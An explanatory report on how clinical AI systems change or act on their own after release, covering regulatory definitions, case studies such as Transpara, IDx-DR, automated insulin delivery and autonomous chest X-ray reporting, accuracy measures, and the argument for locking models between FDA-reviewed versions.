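# Clinical AI that changes or acts on its own after release: autonomy, adaptiveness and patient safety

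## What it means for a released AI system to change or act on its own

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps to detect disease, estimate a patient's risk, or choose and deliver treatment. Developers train most of it on records or images from past patients. They test it, a regulator reviews the results, and hospitals then use it for years. How well that early test protects later patients depends a good deal on the system's adaptiveness and autonomy. Adaptiveness is how much the system's own behaviour keeps changing after release. Autonomy is how far it makes or carries out decisions without a person approving them first.

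Transpara, a commercial program that reads breast X-rays (mammograms), has changed since its release. It scores each screening examination from 1 to 10, where 1 to 7 means a low risk of cancer and 10 a high one. Between versions 1.7 and 2.1, its maker, ScreenPoint Medical, altered the program's architecture and trained it on more data. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran both versions on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. For a 53-year-old woman with a four-millimetre tumour, the score rose from 5 with the older version to 10 with the newer one. Of the 737 cancers that screening had found, 58 received a score of 10 only from the newer version and 11 only from the older one. A hospital that switched from version 1.7 to 2.1 would have seen the same product name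 but different scores for some of the same images.

### Autonomy and adaptiveness in the OECD and EU definitions

The terms "autonomy" and "adaptiveness" come from attempts to define AI for lawmakers. In November 2023 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of them wealthy, approved a revised definition. It describes an AI system as a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect physical or virtual environments. It adds that AI systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment", meaning after they go into use.

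The OECD's *What is AI?* summarises the explanatory memorandum that accompanies the definition. Autonomy there means the degree to which a system can "learn or act without human involvement" once people have delegated a task to it. Adaptiveness mostly concerns machine-learning systems whose models keep evolving after their initial development, such as a speech recogniser that adjusts to one person's voice. According to the memorandum, this matters to regulators because the assurances a maker gave at release may no longer hold if the system adapts. The maker would need to give them for "all future versions of the system under all possible future data trajectories". That is much harder than vouching for one fixed program, though automated tests inside the adaptation process can make it somewhat easier.

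The OECD's account of autonomy includes learning as well as acting, so it overlaps with adaptiveness. In medicine, it is clearer to use "adaptiveness" for all learning and "autonomy" only for who approves a decision.

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, borrows most of the OECD's wording. It defines an AI system as having some level of autonomy and adds that the system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which are not binding, interpret this to mean that autonomy is necessary and adaptiveness is optional. A program that reads mammograms is therefore still an AI system in EU law even if all its parameters are frozen. The autonomy required is also small. A program has enough if it produces a recommendation by itself, even if a person has to type in the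 data first.

The Commission describes autonomy and adaptiveness as "different dimensions" of how a system functions, and clinical examples are easy to find for every combination.

| | Behaviour stays fixed until a new release | Behaviour goes on changing in use |
|---|---|---|
| **A person approves the decision** | A mammogram reader whose score a radiologist weighs before deciding | A warning score for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that retrains itself on the hospital's records, while a doctor decides on treatment |
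| **The system decides or acts without approval** | A reader of eye photographs that issues a screening result for diabetic eye disease with no doctor looking at the image | An insulin controller that keeps adjusting to its wearer and delivers the doses itself |

Acting autonomously and changing after release are separate properties. The eye-reading system could run the same code for ten years with nobody in place to catch its mistakes. The sepsis score takes no action on patients itself, but by next month it may differ from the version its maker tested.

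### Six sources of change

A tester can check whether a system has changed, or only its surroundings have, by giving it the same input before and after and comparing the outputs. The Commission's guidelines describe adaptation in these terms, as does the glossary in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, wrote for its advisers. The check is harder for generative AI, which produces text or images, because it can give different answers to the same question even when it has not changed. A tester then has to ask the question many times and compare the spread of answers.

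The most obvious way for a released AI system to change is by learning from new data. In continual learning, a model updates its parameters (the internal numbers set during training) repeatedly or automatically, using cases that arrive while it is in use. A locked model's parameters stay fixed until the maker releases a new version. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any AI device with an unlocked model.

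Scheduled retraining is slower. The maker collects newer data, retrains the model and releases a new version, much as ScreenPoint did with Transpara. The model is locked between releases, so someone can test each version before it is used on patients, though this doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

Some systems adjust to an individual patient or user. Two people may leave the clinic with identical insulin controllers that behave differently a month later. If the maker fixes the rule for adjusting at release, it can test that rule and its limits in advance, even though it cannot know each wearer's eventual settings.

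Products that use large language models can change without any training. They run on a prompt, meaning standing written instructions, and many of them look up passages in a collection of documents before they answer. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper and not a statement of policy. A summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), lists prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails, along with the model itself, among the parts through which a device may change. For example, if an administrator replaces one dosing guideline in the folder that a chatbot searches, the chatbot's advice on that drug can change even though the model's parameters have not.

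The company that sells a device often builds it on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model owned by another company, which can release a new model when it chooses. In guidance on bought-in software, the FDA warned that a device maker using such software "generally gives up software life cycle control, but still bears the responsibility" for safe performance, and it sees a similar loss of control with foundation models. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary of the August paper, notes that the maker has to evaluate the finished device, whatever model it uses. The FDA is still asking which contracts and technical controls would let a maker notice a supplier's update and respond to it.

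Finally, a hospital can change while the model stays the same. New scanners, new kinds of patients and new record-keeping habits change the program's inputs so that they no longer match its original data, a mismatch that specialists call dataset shift. The University of Glasgow reports that when researchers ran a breast-screening program called Mia on about 55,000 past cases from Scotland, its performance depended on the X-ray equipment and that equipment's software.

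A change in the hospital does not count as adaptiveness under the same-input check, because the system would still give an old mammogram the same score. The other five sources of change all count, to differing degrees. EU law uses a narrower definition, since the Act's recitals explain adaptiveness as "self-learning capabilities". That phrase fits a model that learns in use or tunes itself to its wearer. It does not fit well when a chatbot's supplier swaps the foundation model overnight, although patients may notice that swap far more. The wider definition is more useful for safety because an old test result stops describing a product once its behaviour changes, no matter who or what changed it.

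### A ladder of autonomy

Autonomy also comes in degrees. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) reports that the FDA's discussion paper has four: non-directive (informing), action-directing (recommending), action-taking with a health professional's supervision, and fully autonomous (acting alone). The agency pairs this scale with a second one for how much harm a wrong output could do.

A system that informs gives only a fact or an estimate. Arnold & Porter cite the paper's example of a risk score for a future heart or circulatory event. A system that recommends suggests a particular action, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care, but a person still has to carry it out. A supervised system acts itself while a clinician watches and can stop it, as when a ventilator adjusts a patient's oxygen with a nurse at the bedside. A system acts alone when its decision takes effect without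 anyone reviewing it first.

The lower levels of autonomy overlap, as the FDA acknowledges. A chatbot can start with general information and become more directive over several turns, moving from informing to recommending within ten minutes. If the program addresses patients directly, the patient decides whether to accept its advice, and may be less able than a doctor to judge whether it is reliable.

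A product's rung depends on how a hospital uses it as well as on how its maker built it, so a hospital can move a system up the ladder by rearranging its own work, with no change to the software. In many European breast screening programmes, for example, two radiologists read every examination. Larsen and colleagues list several uses for mammogram AI in such a programme. It can advise the radiologists as they read, replace part of the human reading, or sort examinations into those that get two readers and those that get one. The score may be identical in each use, but when the software does the sorting, an examination with a low score can lose its second reader before any radiologist has looked at it.

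### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive value and calibration

Whether an update has helped patients, or a system is fit to act alone, depends on how often the system misses disease and how often it raises false alarms. The table below uses the Norwegian counts for Transpara 2.1 and treats a score of 10 as an alarm. "Cancer" means that doctors diagnosed breast cancer after the screening examination or within about two years of it. The table counts examinations rather than women, because many of the women attended more than once.

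| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alarm (score 10)** | 778 | 11,827 | 12,605 |
| **No alarm (score 1–9)** | 159 | 104,945 | 105,104 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116,772 | 117,709 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease for whom the alarm goes off, here 778 out of 937, or 83%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease for whom it does not go off, here 104,945 out of 116,772, or 90%.

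Lowering the alarm's cut-off score, or threshold, from 10 to 9 would catch 55 more cancers but raise about 11,500 more false alarms. Somebody has to choose the cut-off, and an update can change its effect. With version 1.7 and the same cut-off of 10, the alarm would have caught 46 fewer cancers and raised 596 fewer false alarms.

Positive predictive value is the probability that a patient has the disease once the alarm has gone off, which is what a patient is likely to want to know. Here it is 778 out of 12,605, or about 6%. It is this low despite a specificity of 90% because only 8 in 1,000 examinations involved a cancer, so even a small error rate among healthy patients produces far more false alarms than true ones. In a clinic where one patient in ten has cancer, the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a positive predictive value of nearly half. This measure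 can therefore change a great deal when only the patients have changed.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. Transpara's score from 1 to 10 is a ranking, not a probability, but a similar program could print percentages instead. If it printed 6% for the examinations in the top row, it would be well calibrated for that group, because about 6 in 100 of them involved a cancer. If it printed 20%, it would be badly calibrated, even if it put every examination in the same order and set off the same alarms. A doctor who offers a biopsy to anyone with a predicted risk above 10% would then offer one to the whole group.

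All of these figures depend on which cases count as cancer. The Norwegian radiologists had read the images without Transpara, and nobody followed up its alarms at the time. The table therefore lists a slow-growing tumour that the program flagged, but that doctors diagnosed only three years later, as a false alarm.

### What a medical device regulator does

Before a product goes on sale, a regulator decides whether it is a medical device and, if so, whether the evidence supports its intended use, meaning the medical purpose, patients and users that the maker names. In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease is generally a device, but hospital administration software is not. The FDA assigns each device to one of three classes, with stricter controls for higher risk. A high-risk device needs premarket approval. A device of low to moderate risk can use a shorter procedure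 called 510(k) if a comparable product is already legally on the market. If there is none, the maker files a De Novo request. Most of the lowest-risk devices skip review before sale. In the European Union, devices carry a CE mark, and all but the lowest-risk ones need an independent body to check the maker's evidence first.

After the sale, most of the work falls to the maker, which must investigate complaints and report deaths and serious injuries, while the regulator can inspect the company and have a dangerous product recalled. The maker must also test its design changes, and significant ones may need a new authorisation. These duties rest on the assumption that somebody decides on each change and makes it at a particular time. Lenz points out that this is a problem for generative AI, because under the FDA's quality rules a design change triggers new verification after release, but a generative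 AI product may change continuously, or its performance may drift when nobody has modified anything.

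## Clinical systems compared by how much they change and how much they do alone

Autonomous software that reads eye photographs and insulin controllers that adjust themselves are already in use. In Europe, software can also report on normal chest X-rays without a radiologist reading the images. Assistants built on foundation models often leave more of the decision to people, but they are harder to keep unchanged.

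### IDx-DR: a locked model that makes a diagnosis

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR (now called LumineticsCore) moves the examination to the primary care clinic. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI the FDA authorised in any field of medicine.

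A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the macula, the area responsible for sharp vision. The software checks whether the pictures are good enough. If three attempts fail, it recommends drops to widen the pupils, and the staff member tries again. Separate detectors then search for bleeding, fatty deposits and small bulges in the blood vessels, and another algorithm combines their findings, without a doctor having to look at the photographs. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* (2022), a medical software firm's repost of the FDA's summary, lists three possible results: the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, the patient does not and should return in 12 months, or the pictures are too poor to judge.

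In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten US primary care practices to test the software. Its maker, IDx, funded the trial, and Abràmoff had founded the company, so an outside firm locked the software beforehand and kept IDx away from it until the data were final. Specialist photographers took a second set of pictures, covering more than twice as much of the retina, and scanned the retina's thickness. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded these pictures and scans without knowing the software's results.

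The researchers could analyse data from 819 participants. The software detected 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy, a category that includes swelling of the macula. This is a sensitivity of 87%, with a confidence interval of 82% to 91%. The software cleared 556 of the 621 others, a specificity of 90%, or 91% after a correction for the extra high-risk patients the researchers had recruited. The sensitivity was above the trial's 85% target, but the formal test was whether it exceeded 75%.

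Among the 581 people whom the software cleared, 25 had the disease, or about 1 in 23. It detected every case of the most advanced form, but missed 3 of the 19 people whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula. Overall, it missed one case in eight. Abràmoff and colleagues compare this with earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, examining eyes directly, found between 33% and 73% of cases by the same grading standard. The software could therefore be an improvement, especially for patients who would otherwise not be examined.

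A patient whose disease the software misses is told nothing is urgent and may go a year or more without treatment. The software also looks for only one disease, so it did not flag six participants with a possible sign of glaucoma or 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration. An eye doctor might have noticed these signs.

IDx-DR is locked, although the US regulation for this type of product (eCFR) describes such products as software with "an adaptive algorithm". The regulation requires a protocol that states how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For IDx-DR, a change that large requires a new application to the FDA.

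The FDA has cleared two such applications. The first (also reposted by Innolitics, 2021) mostly concerned the screens that guide the operator, and the company supplied no new clinical data. The second, in 2022, replaced the part of the software that judges image quality. The company, by then called Digital Diagnostics, ran the new version on the pictures from the original trial. Sensitivity and specificity barely changed, but the software reached a result for 809 of 850 people, ten fewer than before. The test may have put the new version at a slight disadvantage, because operators in the trial had retaken pictures until the old quality check accepted them and could not do the same for the new one.

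The analysis runs on the company's servers, so a clinic has little control over which version it uses. The 2022 release does show the version number on the clinic's screen.

The software needed a new trial when it was adapted to a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture per eye and captures less of the retina. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024), sensitivity was 81.5% and specificity 82.2% among 567 patients with usable results. The software missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease. Expert readers given the same pictures missed those 14 and nine more, so much of the problem lay in the pictures. The researchers calculate that the handheld version would still find more cases overall than the desktop version if it reached at least 1.07 times as many patients. That is a good argument for using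 it in clinics with no camera, but a clinic that already has the desktop camera would lose accuracy by switching.

Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*, a list of US clearances up to July 2026, shows the 2022 version as the company's latest. AccessGUDID's *DEVICE*, an entry in a US government database, records that version as in commercial distribution.

Digital Diagnostics accepts liability for the software's performance, an arrangement that the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls "innovative but exceptional". *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* summarises the position of Abràmoff and co-authors that the maker of an autonomous system should answer for harm if the clinic used it properly and for its authorised purpose. The clinic remains responsible for proper use. If a clinic screened someone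 with known retinopathy, for example, it would be outside the intended use and could not count on the maker to accept liability.

In *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* (2023), Saenz, Harned, Abràmoff and colleagues add that makers can buy insurance or cap their total liability in contracts with hospitals. They expect courts to favour doctors who follow a well-tested system, but say that only lawsuits will settle the matter.

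### Insulin delivery that adjusts to one person

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to supply it themselves. Too little can lead to a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, and too much can cause a seizure or unconsciousness. Automated insulin delivery takes over part of the dosing by linking a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump.

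In an automated insulin system, a sensor sends a glucose reading every five minutes, a program predicts where glucose is heading, and the pump changes the flow of insulin. The program then uses later readings to adjust the dose again. Control-IQ, from the US company Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead. In its standard mode, it reduces the background flow if glucose is heading down and stops it if the prediction falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). If the prediction is above 180, it can add an extra dose. It makes these adjustments without anyone's approval. Engineers call such systems "hybrid" because the wearer still has to enter meals into the pump. Injected insulin acts too slowly for the system to wait until glucose has risen.

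Controllers differ in how much they adapt. Control-IQ relies heavily on settings that the wearer or the clinic enters, such as the usual background rate and how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose. Insulet's Omnipod 5 also updates its own estimate of the wearer's daily insulin needs at each pump change, about every three days, and uses that estimate to set the background dosing. If a teenager needs more insulin during a growth spurt, the baseline can rise without anyone changing it.

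Fixed limits restrict how the program acts on its predictions. Control-IQ's automatic extra doses are only 60% of what the wearer's settings call for, and the pump gives at most one an hour. The wearer can also turn the automation off.

This kind of adaptation is much narrower than retraining a model, which can alter millions of parameters and change the results for every patient at once. An insulin controller changes a few numbers for one person, under a fixed rule. Developers can test it before release on many simulated patients, including some whose needs change suddenly. Saenz and colleagues do not count insulin pumps as AI, because the pumps follow relatively simple predefined rules. That view would explain how adaptive controllers were on sale when the FDA had not yet authorised any AI device with an unlocked model.

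The loop also reveals many dosing errors quickly. If the pump gives slightly too much insulin, the next readings will usually show glucose falling, and the program can cut the flow, though it cannot remove insulin already in the body. A faulty sensor is more dangerous because, if it reads too high, the program may add unneeded insulin, and further readings from the same sensor may hide the mistake.

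*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, describes a randomised trial of Control-IQ in children aged two to five. Wadwa and colleagues (2023) assigned 68 children to Control-IQ and 34 to their usual insulin treatment with a glucose sensor. Over 13 weeks, the share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 57% to 69% in the Control-IQ group and from 55% to 56% in the other group. After adjustment, the Control-IQ group spent about three more hours a day in range than the other group.

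*Closed-loop therapy*, another review, reports a similar rise with Omnipod 5, from 57% to 68%, in a 13-week study of 80 children of the same ages. Time below 70 mg/dL also fell, from 3.4% to 2.5%. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes. Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ*, note that no randomised trial has compared the commercial hybrid systems directly. The evidence that automation works is therefore much stronger than the evidence that more adaptation improves it. Control-IQ has had US authorisation since 2019 and Omnipod 5 since 2022.

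### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Many chest X-rays show nothing wrong. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, an evidence review, cites studies in which 1% to 20% of chest X-rays were abnormal. Radiologists are in short supply, which makes it attractive to have software report the clearly normal X-rays and leave the rest to them. ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received a CE mark for this purpose in 2022.

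*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* describes a test of Lunit INSIGHT CXR3, a program that scores each film from 0 to 100 for ten abnormalities, such as nodules or fluid around the lungs. The researchers subtracted the highest of the ten scores from 100 to get a "normality" score, so a film whose highest score is 8 has a normality of 92. A film counts as normal if its normality score is above the cut-off, so the software does not need to recognise a healthy chest directly.

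A higher cut-off releases fewer abnormal films but leaves more normal ones for the radiologist. One of the two cut-offs in the Lunit test had a specificity of 95%. Because the task was to identify normal films, this means 95% of abnormal films would stay with a radiologist and 5% would be released without one. The other cut-off was the product's recommended setting, which Lunit had designed for finding abnormalities. The program has a CE mark, but Lunit did not design it to pick out normal films. A hospital that used it to report normal films without a radiologist would be using it for a different task.

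Published error rates vary with both the software and the patients. In *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, a program correctly flagged 62 of 64 abnormal films and cleared 346 of 458 normal ones (76%). It missed 3% of the abnormal films, but there were so few of them that the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 11%. The same paper cites a Danish study of a similar product that missed only 0.9% of abnormal films but cleared just 28% of normal ones.

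How often a "normal" report is wrong depends on the mix of patients as well as the software. In the first evaluation, 2 of the 348 cleared films were abnormal, or 1 in 174. The published rates imply that about 1 in 13 "normal" reports would be wrong in the Danish study, although the Danish result looks safer. Only about 28% of all the films in that study were normal, because many came from emergency departments and hospital wards. For every 1,000 films, the software would therefore clear about 78 normal ones and six or seven abnormal ones. With the first evaluation's mix of patients, the Danish product's rates would imply an error in only about 1 in 220 "normal" reports. A hospital therefore needs to test the cut-off on its own patients before it lets the software report alone.

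Some of these errors, such as a missed old rib fracture, may make no difference, but a missed tumour could go untreated until the patient has symptoms. A radiologist might also catch a change by comparing the film with an earlier one, but the Lunit program does not make that comparison. As with IDx-DR, new releases can change the results. Whoever controls the cut-off can also change how many patients go without a human reader.

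### Assistants built on foundation models

An assistant built on a large language model accepts a much wider range of information. A patient may describe symptoms in ordinary speech, or a clinician may supply notes and test results. The product sends this information and its own prompt to the model, which produces a reply, a summary or a draft report.

How much the assistant does alone depends on the product. Aidoc, a medical imaging company, is developing a feature that interprets chest X-rays and drafts reports. The feature has little autonomy if a radiologist checks and signs each draft. The company Limbic provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Nobody can approve each reply before the patient hears it, and the conversation is the treatment. Pilots in Utah give AI even more autonomy by letting it renew some prescriptions.

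The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. Aidoc's feature has a "breakthrough" designation, which gives a company closer contact with the agency during development but does not authorise a product for sale. Limbic is part of an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which exempts companies from the usual authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. In 2024 Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors to give personalised wellness advice, and said it did not have to submit the feature to the FDA first.

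If a company in Limbic's position rents its language model, it has to manage the supplier's updates as well as its own. Suppliers often offer dated versions that stay the same for a while, which gives the company time to test a replacement. Eventually they withdraw old versions, and the company has to move to a new one, which may respond differently to prompts that the old version answered safely in tests.

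The FDA has proposed that a supplier could voluntarily give it a confidential file about a foundation model, which the agency could consult when reviewing a medical product that uses the model. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, compares this to a capsule manufacturer that shows the regulator its recipe without revealing it to the drug company. Such a file would help only if the supplier kept it up to date. Kayla Cristales, another lawyer, expects the FDA to rely heavily on companies to report how their products change.

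The harm from a failure depends on what the assistant is for. A radiologist may correct an invented finding in a draft report before it affects anyone. A therapy agent that fails to recognise a suicidal caller could leave that person without urgent help, and switching the agent to a new model could introduce that failure in many calls at once.

### The four systems side by side

The table compares the four systems' autonomy and adaptiveness, along with the harm a failure could do and their regulatory status.

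| System | Autonomy | Adaptiveness | What a failure could do | Regulatory status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **IDx-DR / LumineticsCore** | High: gives a diagnosis without a doctor reading the images | Low: locked between releases | Delay treatment for eye disease, often by a year or more | US authorisation since 2018; latest listed clearance in 2022 |
| **Automated insulin delivery** | High for background and correction doses; the wearer still enters meals | Moderate: some products revise a few settings for one wearer, under a fixed rule | Cause dangerously low or high glucose within hours | Control-IQ and Omnipod 5 authorised in the US |
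| **Autonomous chest X-ray reporting** | High for films above the cut-off; a radiologist reads the rest | Low: changes with a new release or a new cut-off | Leave a tumour or other disease unreported | ChestLink CE-marked in Europe in 2022 |
| **Assistants built on foundation models** | Low for drafts that a clinician checks; high for live therapy or other unsupervised action | Potentially high: the maker can change the instructions and a supplier can change the model | Range from a correctable drafting error to missed urgent danger | No generative AI device authorised by the FDA as of MedTech Dive's 2026 report; some products in a pilot or outside device review |

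## The case for fixing a clinical model at release

One way to govern change in clinical AI is to prevent it between releases. The maker locks the model, a regulator reviews the evidence for the locked version, and every hospital uses that version until the maker has tested a replacement. If the replacement could perform differently on patients, the regulator reviews it too. IDx-DR has worked this way since 2018.

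Few writers defend locking a model as a principle, but regulators have long practised it. Notified bodies are the independent organisations that assess devices for a CE mark, and their German association considered continuously learning AI "in principle not certifiable", according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023). *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that European assessments traditionally centred on whether a device would reproduce the same result. Many of the arguments for locking come from philosophers and computer scientists who study the risks of models that change but do not conclude that makers should lock them.

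### Evidence about one version

A trial measures only the version of the model used in it. The result may not hold for an altered version, because small changes in training can have large effects. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that adding training data can lower a model's accuracy, and that presenting the same data in a different order can produce a substantially different model.

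Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, showed that retraining can help one hospital and harm another. They trained a model at each of three US institutions to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, tested it at the other two, and then retrained it on 5,000 X-rays from the new site. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

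The model from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland scored only 0.65 at a Boston hospital. Retraining raised this to 0.88, but its score on the NIH's own X-rays fell from 0.84 to 0.69. All six pairings showed the same pattern, with an average gain of 0.08 at the new site and loss of 0.18 at the old one. A maker who tested the retrained model only in Boston would have reported a large improvement. Wu and colleagues note that the retraining method matters, so a more careful one might have avoided some of the loss, but the maker would have had to test the model at the NIH again to find out.

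A model that learns in use may change before anyone has run such a test. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, warn of "catastrophic forgetting", in which new learning overwrites old and performance suddenly drops. A model can also learn a misleading pattern, as did a program they cite that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. The correlation in its training data was real, but such a correlation can arise if hospitals treat these patients more intensively, so that fewer of them die. A locked model can contain the same mistake, but testers have a chance to find it before release, and the model cannot learn new ones afterwards.

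Locking a model also limits the damage from sabotage. An attacker who tampers with an image can mislead a locked model about that image, but false data fed to a model that learns in use can affect every later patient.

### A stable tool that is the same everywhere

Errors are easier to investigate when the model is locked. Suppose a model misses a collapsed lung in March and the hospital investigates in November. If the model is locked, investigators can run the same X-ray through the same version and get the same score. They can then try similar X-rays to see how far the problem extends. If the model has updated itself every night since March, they need the version from the day of the error, and the maker may not have kept it. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) lists poor logging and missing records among the reasons people cannot explain a changed output. A maker could archive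 every version, but if 100 hospitals each had a copy that updated nightly, the archive would grow by 36,500 versions a year.

Doctors also learn a tool's weaknesses by using it. A radiologist may discover that a program often mistakes a fold of skin for a collapsed lung, and start to check those alarms more carefully. An update can make that experience misleading. Hatherley cites Bansal and colleagues (2019), who found that updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with a model. Their performance recovered as they learned how the new version behaved, but in a hospital, patients would be at risk in the meantime. Some doctors might also trust a changed result because it came from the newest version, a form of automation bias.

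Doctors already cope with colleagues who change their minds and guidelines that change every few years, but Hatherley argues that a changing model differs from a colleague because a doctor can ask the colleague why the advice is different. A new release of a locked model can cause the same confusion, but releases are less frequent and have known dates, so the hospital can warn its staff. Ferrario and Hatherley point out that a clinician in acute care may have no time to read about an update even when information is available.

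If each hospital's copy of a model learns from local patients, the copies will gradually diverge. Hatherley and Sparrow argue that regulators would then need to monitor every copy, and that the more copies there are, the more likely it is that one will fail badly. A patient who changed hospitals could face different risks from a product with the same name. If every hospital uses the same locked version, a fault that one hospital finds is present in all the others, and the maker can warn them all.

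Identical software can be more accurate at one site than at another, as the NIH model's poor first result in Boston shows. Makers can also use federated learning to keep copies identical without locking them. Hospitals then train a shared model without sending their patients' data elsewhere, though some may be unable to afford the necessary computing systems.

### The rule on significant changes

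US device law already applies much of this reasoning. The maker of a device cleared through the 510(k) procedure must file a new submission before selling a changed version if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to its intended use. A similar rule covers high-risk devices with premarket approval. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), explains how to apply the binding 510(k) rule to software.

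The word "could" makes the rule broad. The rule covers good effects as well as bad ones, so a change that the maker intends as a significant improvement will usually need a submission, even if the maker has tested it successfully. The maker must also compare the new version with the one the FDA last cleared, even if it has released others since, which prevents it from making a large change through a series of small ones. The maker does this assessment itself, but if it decides that no submission is needed, it must record its reasons, and FDA inspectors can ask to see them.

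Many changes fall outside the rule. A maker can usually fix a security hole, enlarge the type on a screen or restore a product to its cleared specification without a new submission. The guidance gives the example of a surgical robot that stops when its position sensors disagree. If the maker lets the instrument move further before the robot stops, the change needs a new 510(k) because it loosens a safeguard. The maker can improve how the software calculates movement without triggering that part of the rule if the robot still stops within the original limit.

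The rule may come to cover fewer AI products. *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026), from the National Center for Health Research, a US think tank, concerns a petition to exempt certain radiology programs from 510(k) submissions. These include programs that help detect disease and others that alert doctors to urgent scans.

The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". Ferrario and Hatherley explain that this means a change to the system's intended purpose, or a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act. A change to a learning system does not count if the maker specified and documented it in that assessment.

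### A retrained alarm with a new threshold

A hypothetical program monitors intensive care patients for life-threatening heart rhythms. It gives each patient a score between 0 and 1 and sounds an alarm if the score reaches a threshold. Its maker tests three set-ups on the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have such a rhythm.

| Model | Threshold | Dangerous rhythms detected (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
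|---|---|---|---|
| **Cleared version** | 0.5 | 45 | 95 |
| **Retrained version** | 0.5 | 45 | 57 |
| **Retrained version** | 0.4 | 48 | 95 |

At the old threshold, the retrained model detects as many dangerous rhythms as before and raises fewer false alarms. The maker then lowers the threshold, so the model detects dangerous rhythms in three more patients but raises as many false alarms as it did before retraining. Compared with the original model, sensitivity rises from 90% to 96% and specificity stays at 90%.

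To decide whether it needs a new 510(k), the maker works through the FDA's questions. The change is neither a security fix nor a repair that restores the cleared specification. It might introduce a new risk of serious harm, because the retrained model could miss rhythms the old one detected. It might also alter a safeguard, if the maker's safety file lists the threshold as one. Even if the maker answers no to both, it must still ask whether the change could significantly affect clinical performance, and here it clearly could. In its guidance, the FDA considers almost the same case, a modified algorithm for detecting dangerous heart rhythms in intensive care, and concludes that the maker should submit a new 510(k).

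Until the FDA clears the new model, the maker cannot sell it and hospitals keep using the old one. If the maker has also enlarged the on-screen text, it can release that change immediately, as long as the change does not depend on the new model.

This delay can be useful even when the new version detects more patients. The 48 could include all five patients whom the old version missed but only 43 of the 45 it detected. Two patients would then miss out on an alarm that the old version would have given them. If both had pacemakers, the new version might be worse for people with pacemakers in general. An outside reviewer could notice this before release, but only by checking which patients each version detected, as well as how many.

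### Locked and adaptive algorithms in the FDA's 2019 paper

In April 2019 the FDA set out how it might regulate models that learn in use, in a discussion paper rather than a rule. *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* defined a locked algorithm as one that always gives the same output for the same input, however much people use it. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. It first learns, for instance from new cases, and an update then puts the changed version into use.

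The FDA described locked and continuously learning algorithms as the two ends of a spectrum. Its definition of "locked" requires an algorithm to give the same output each time it receives the same input, so a chatbot whose answers to the same question vary would not count as locked, even if its parameters were fixed.

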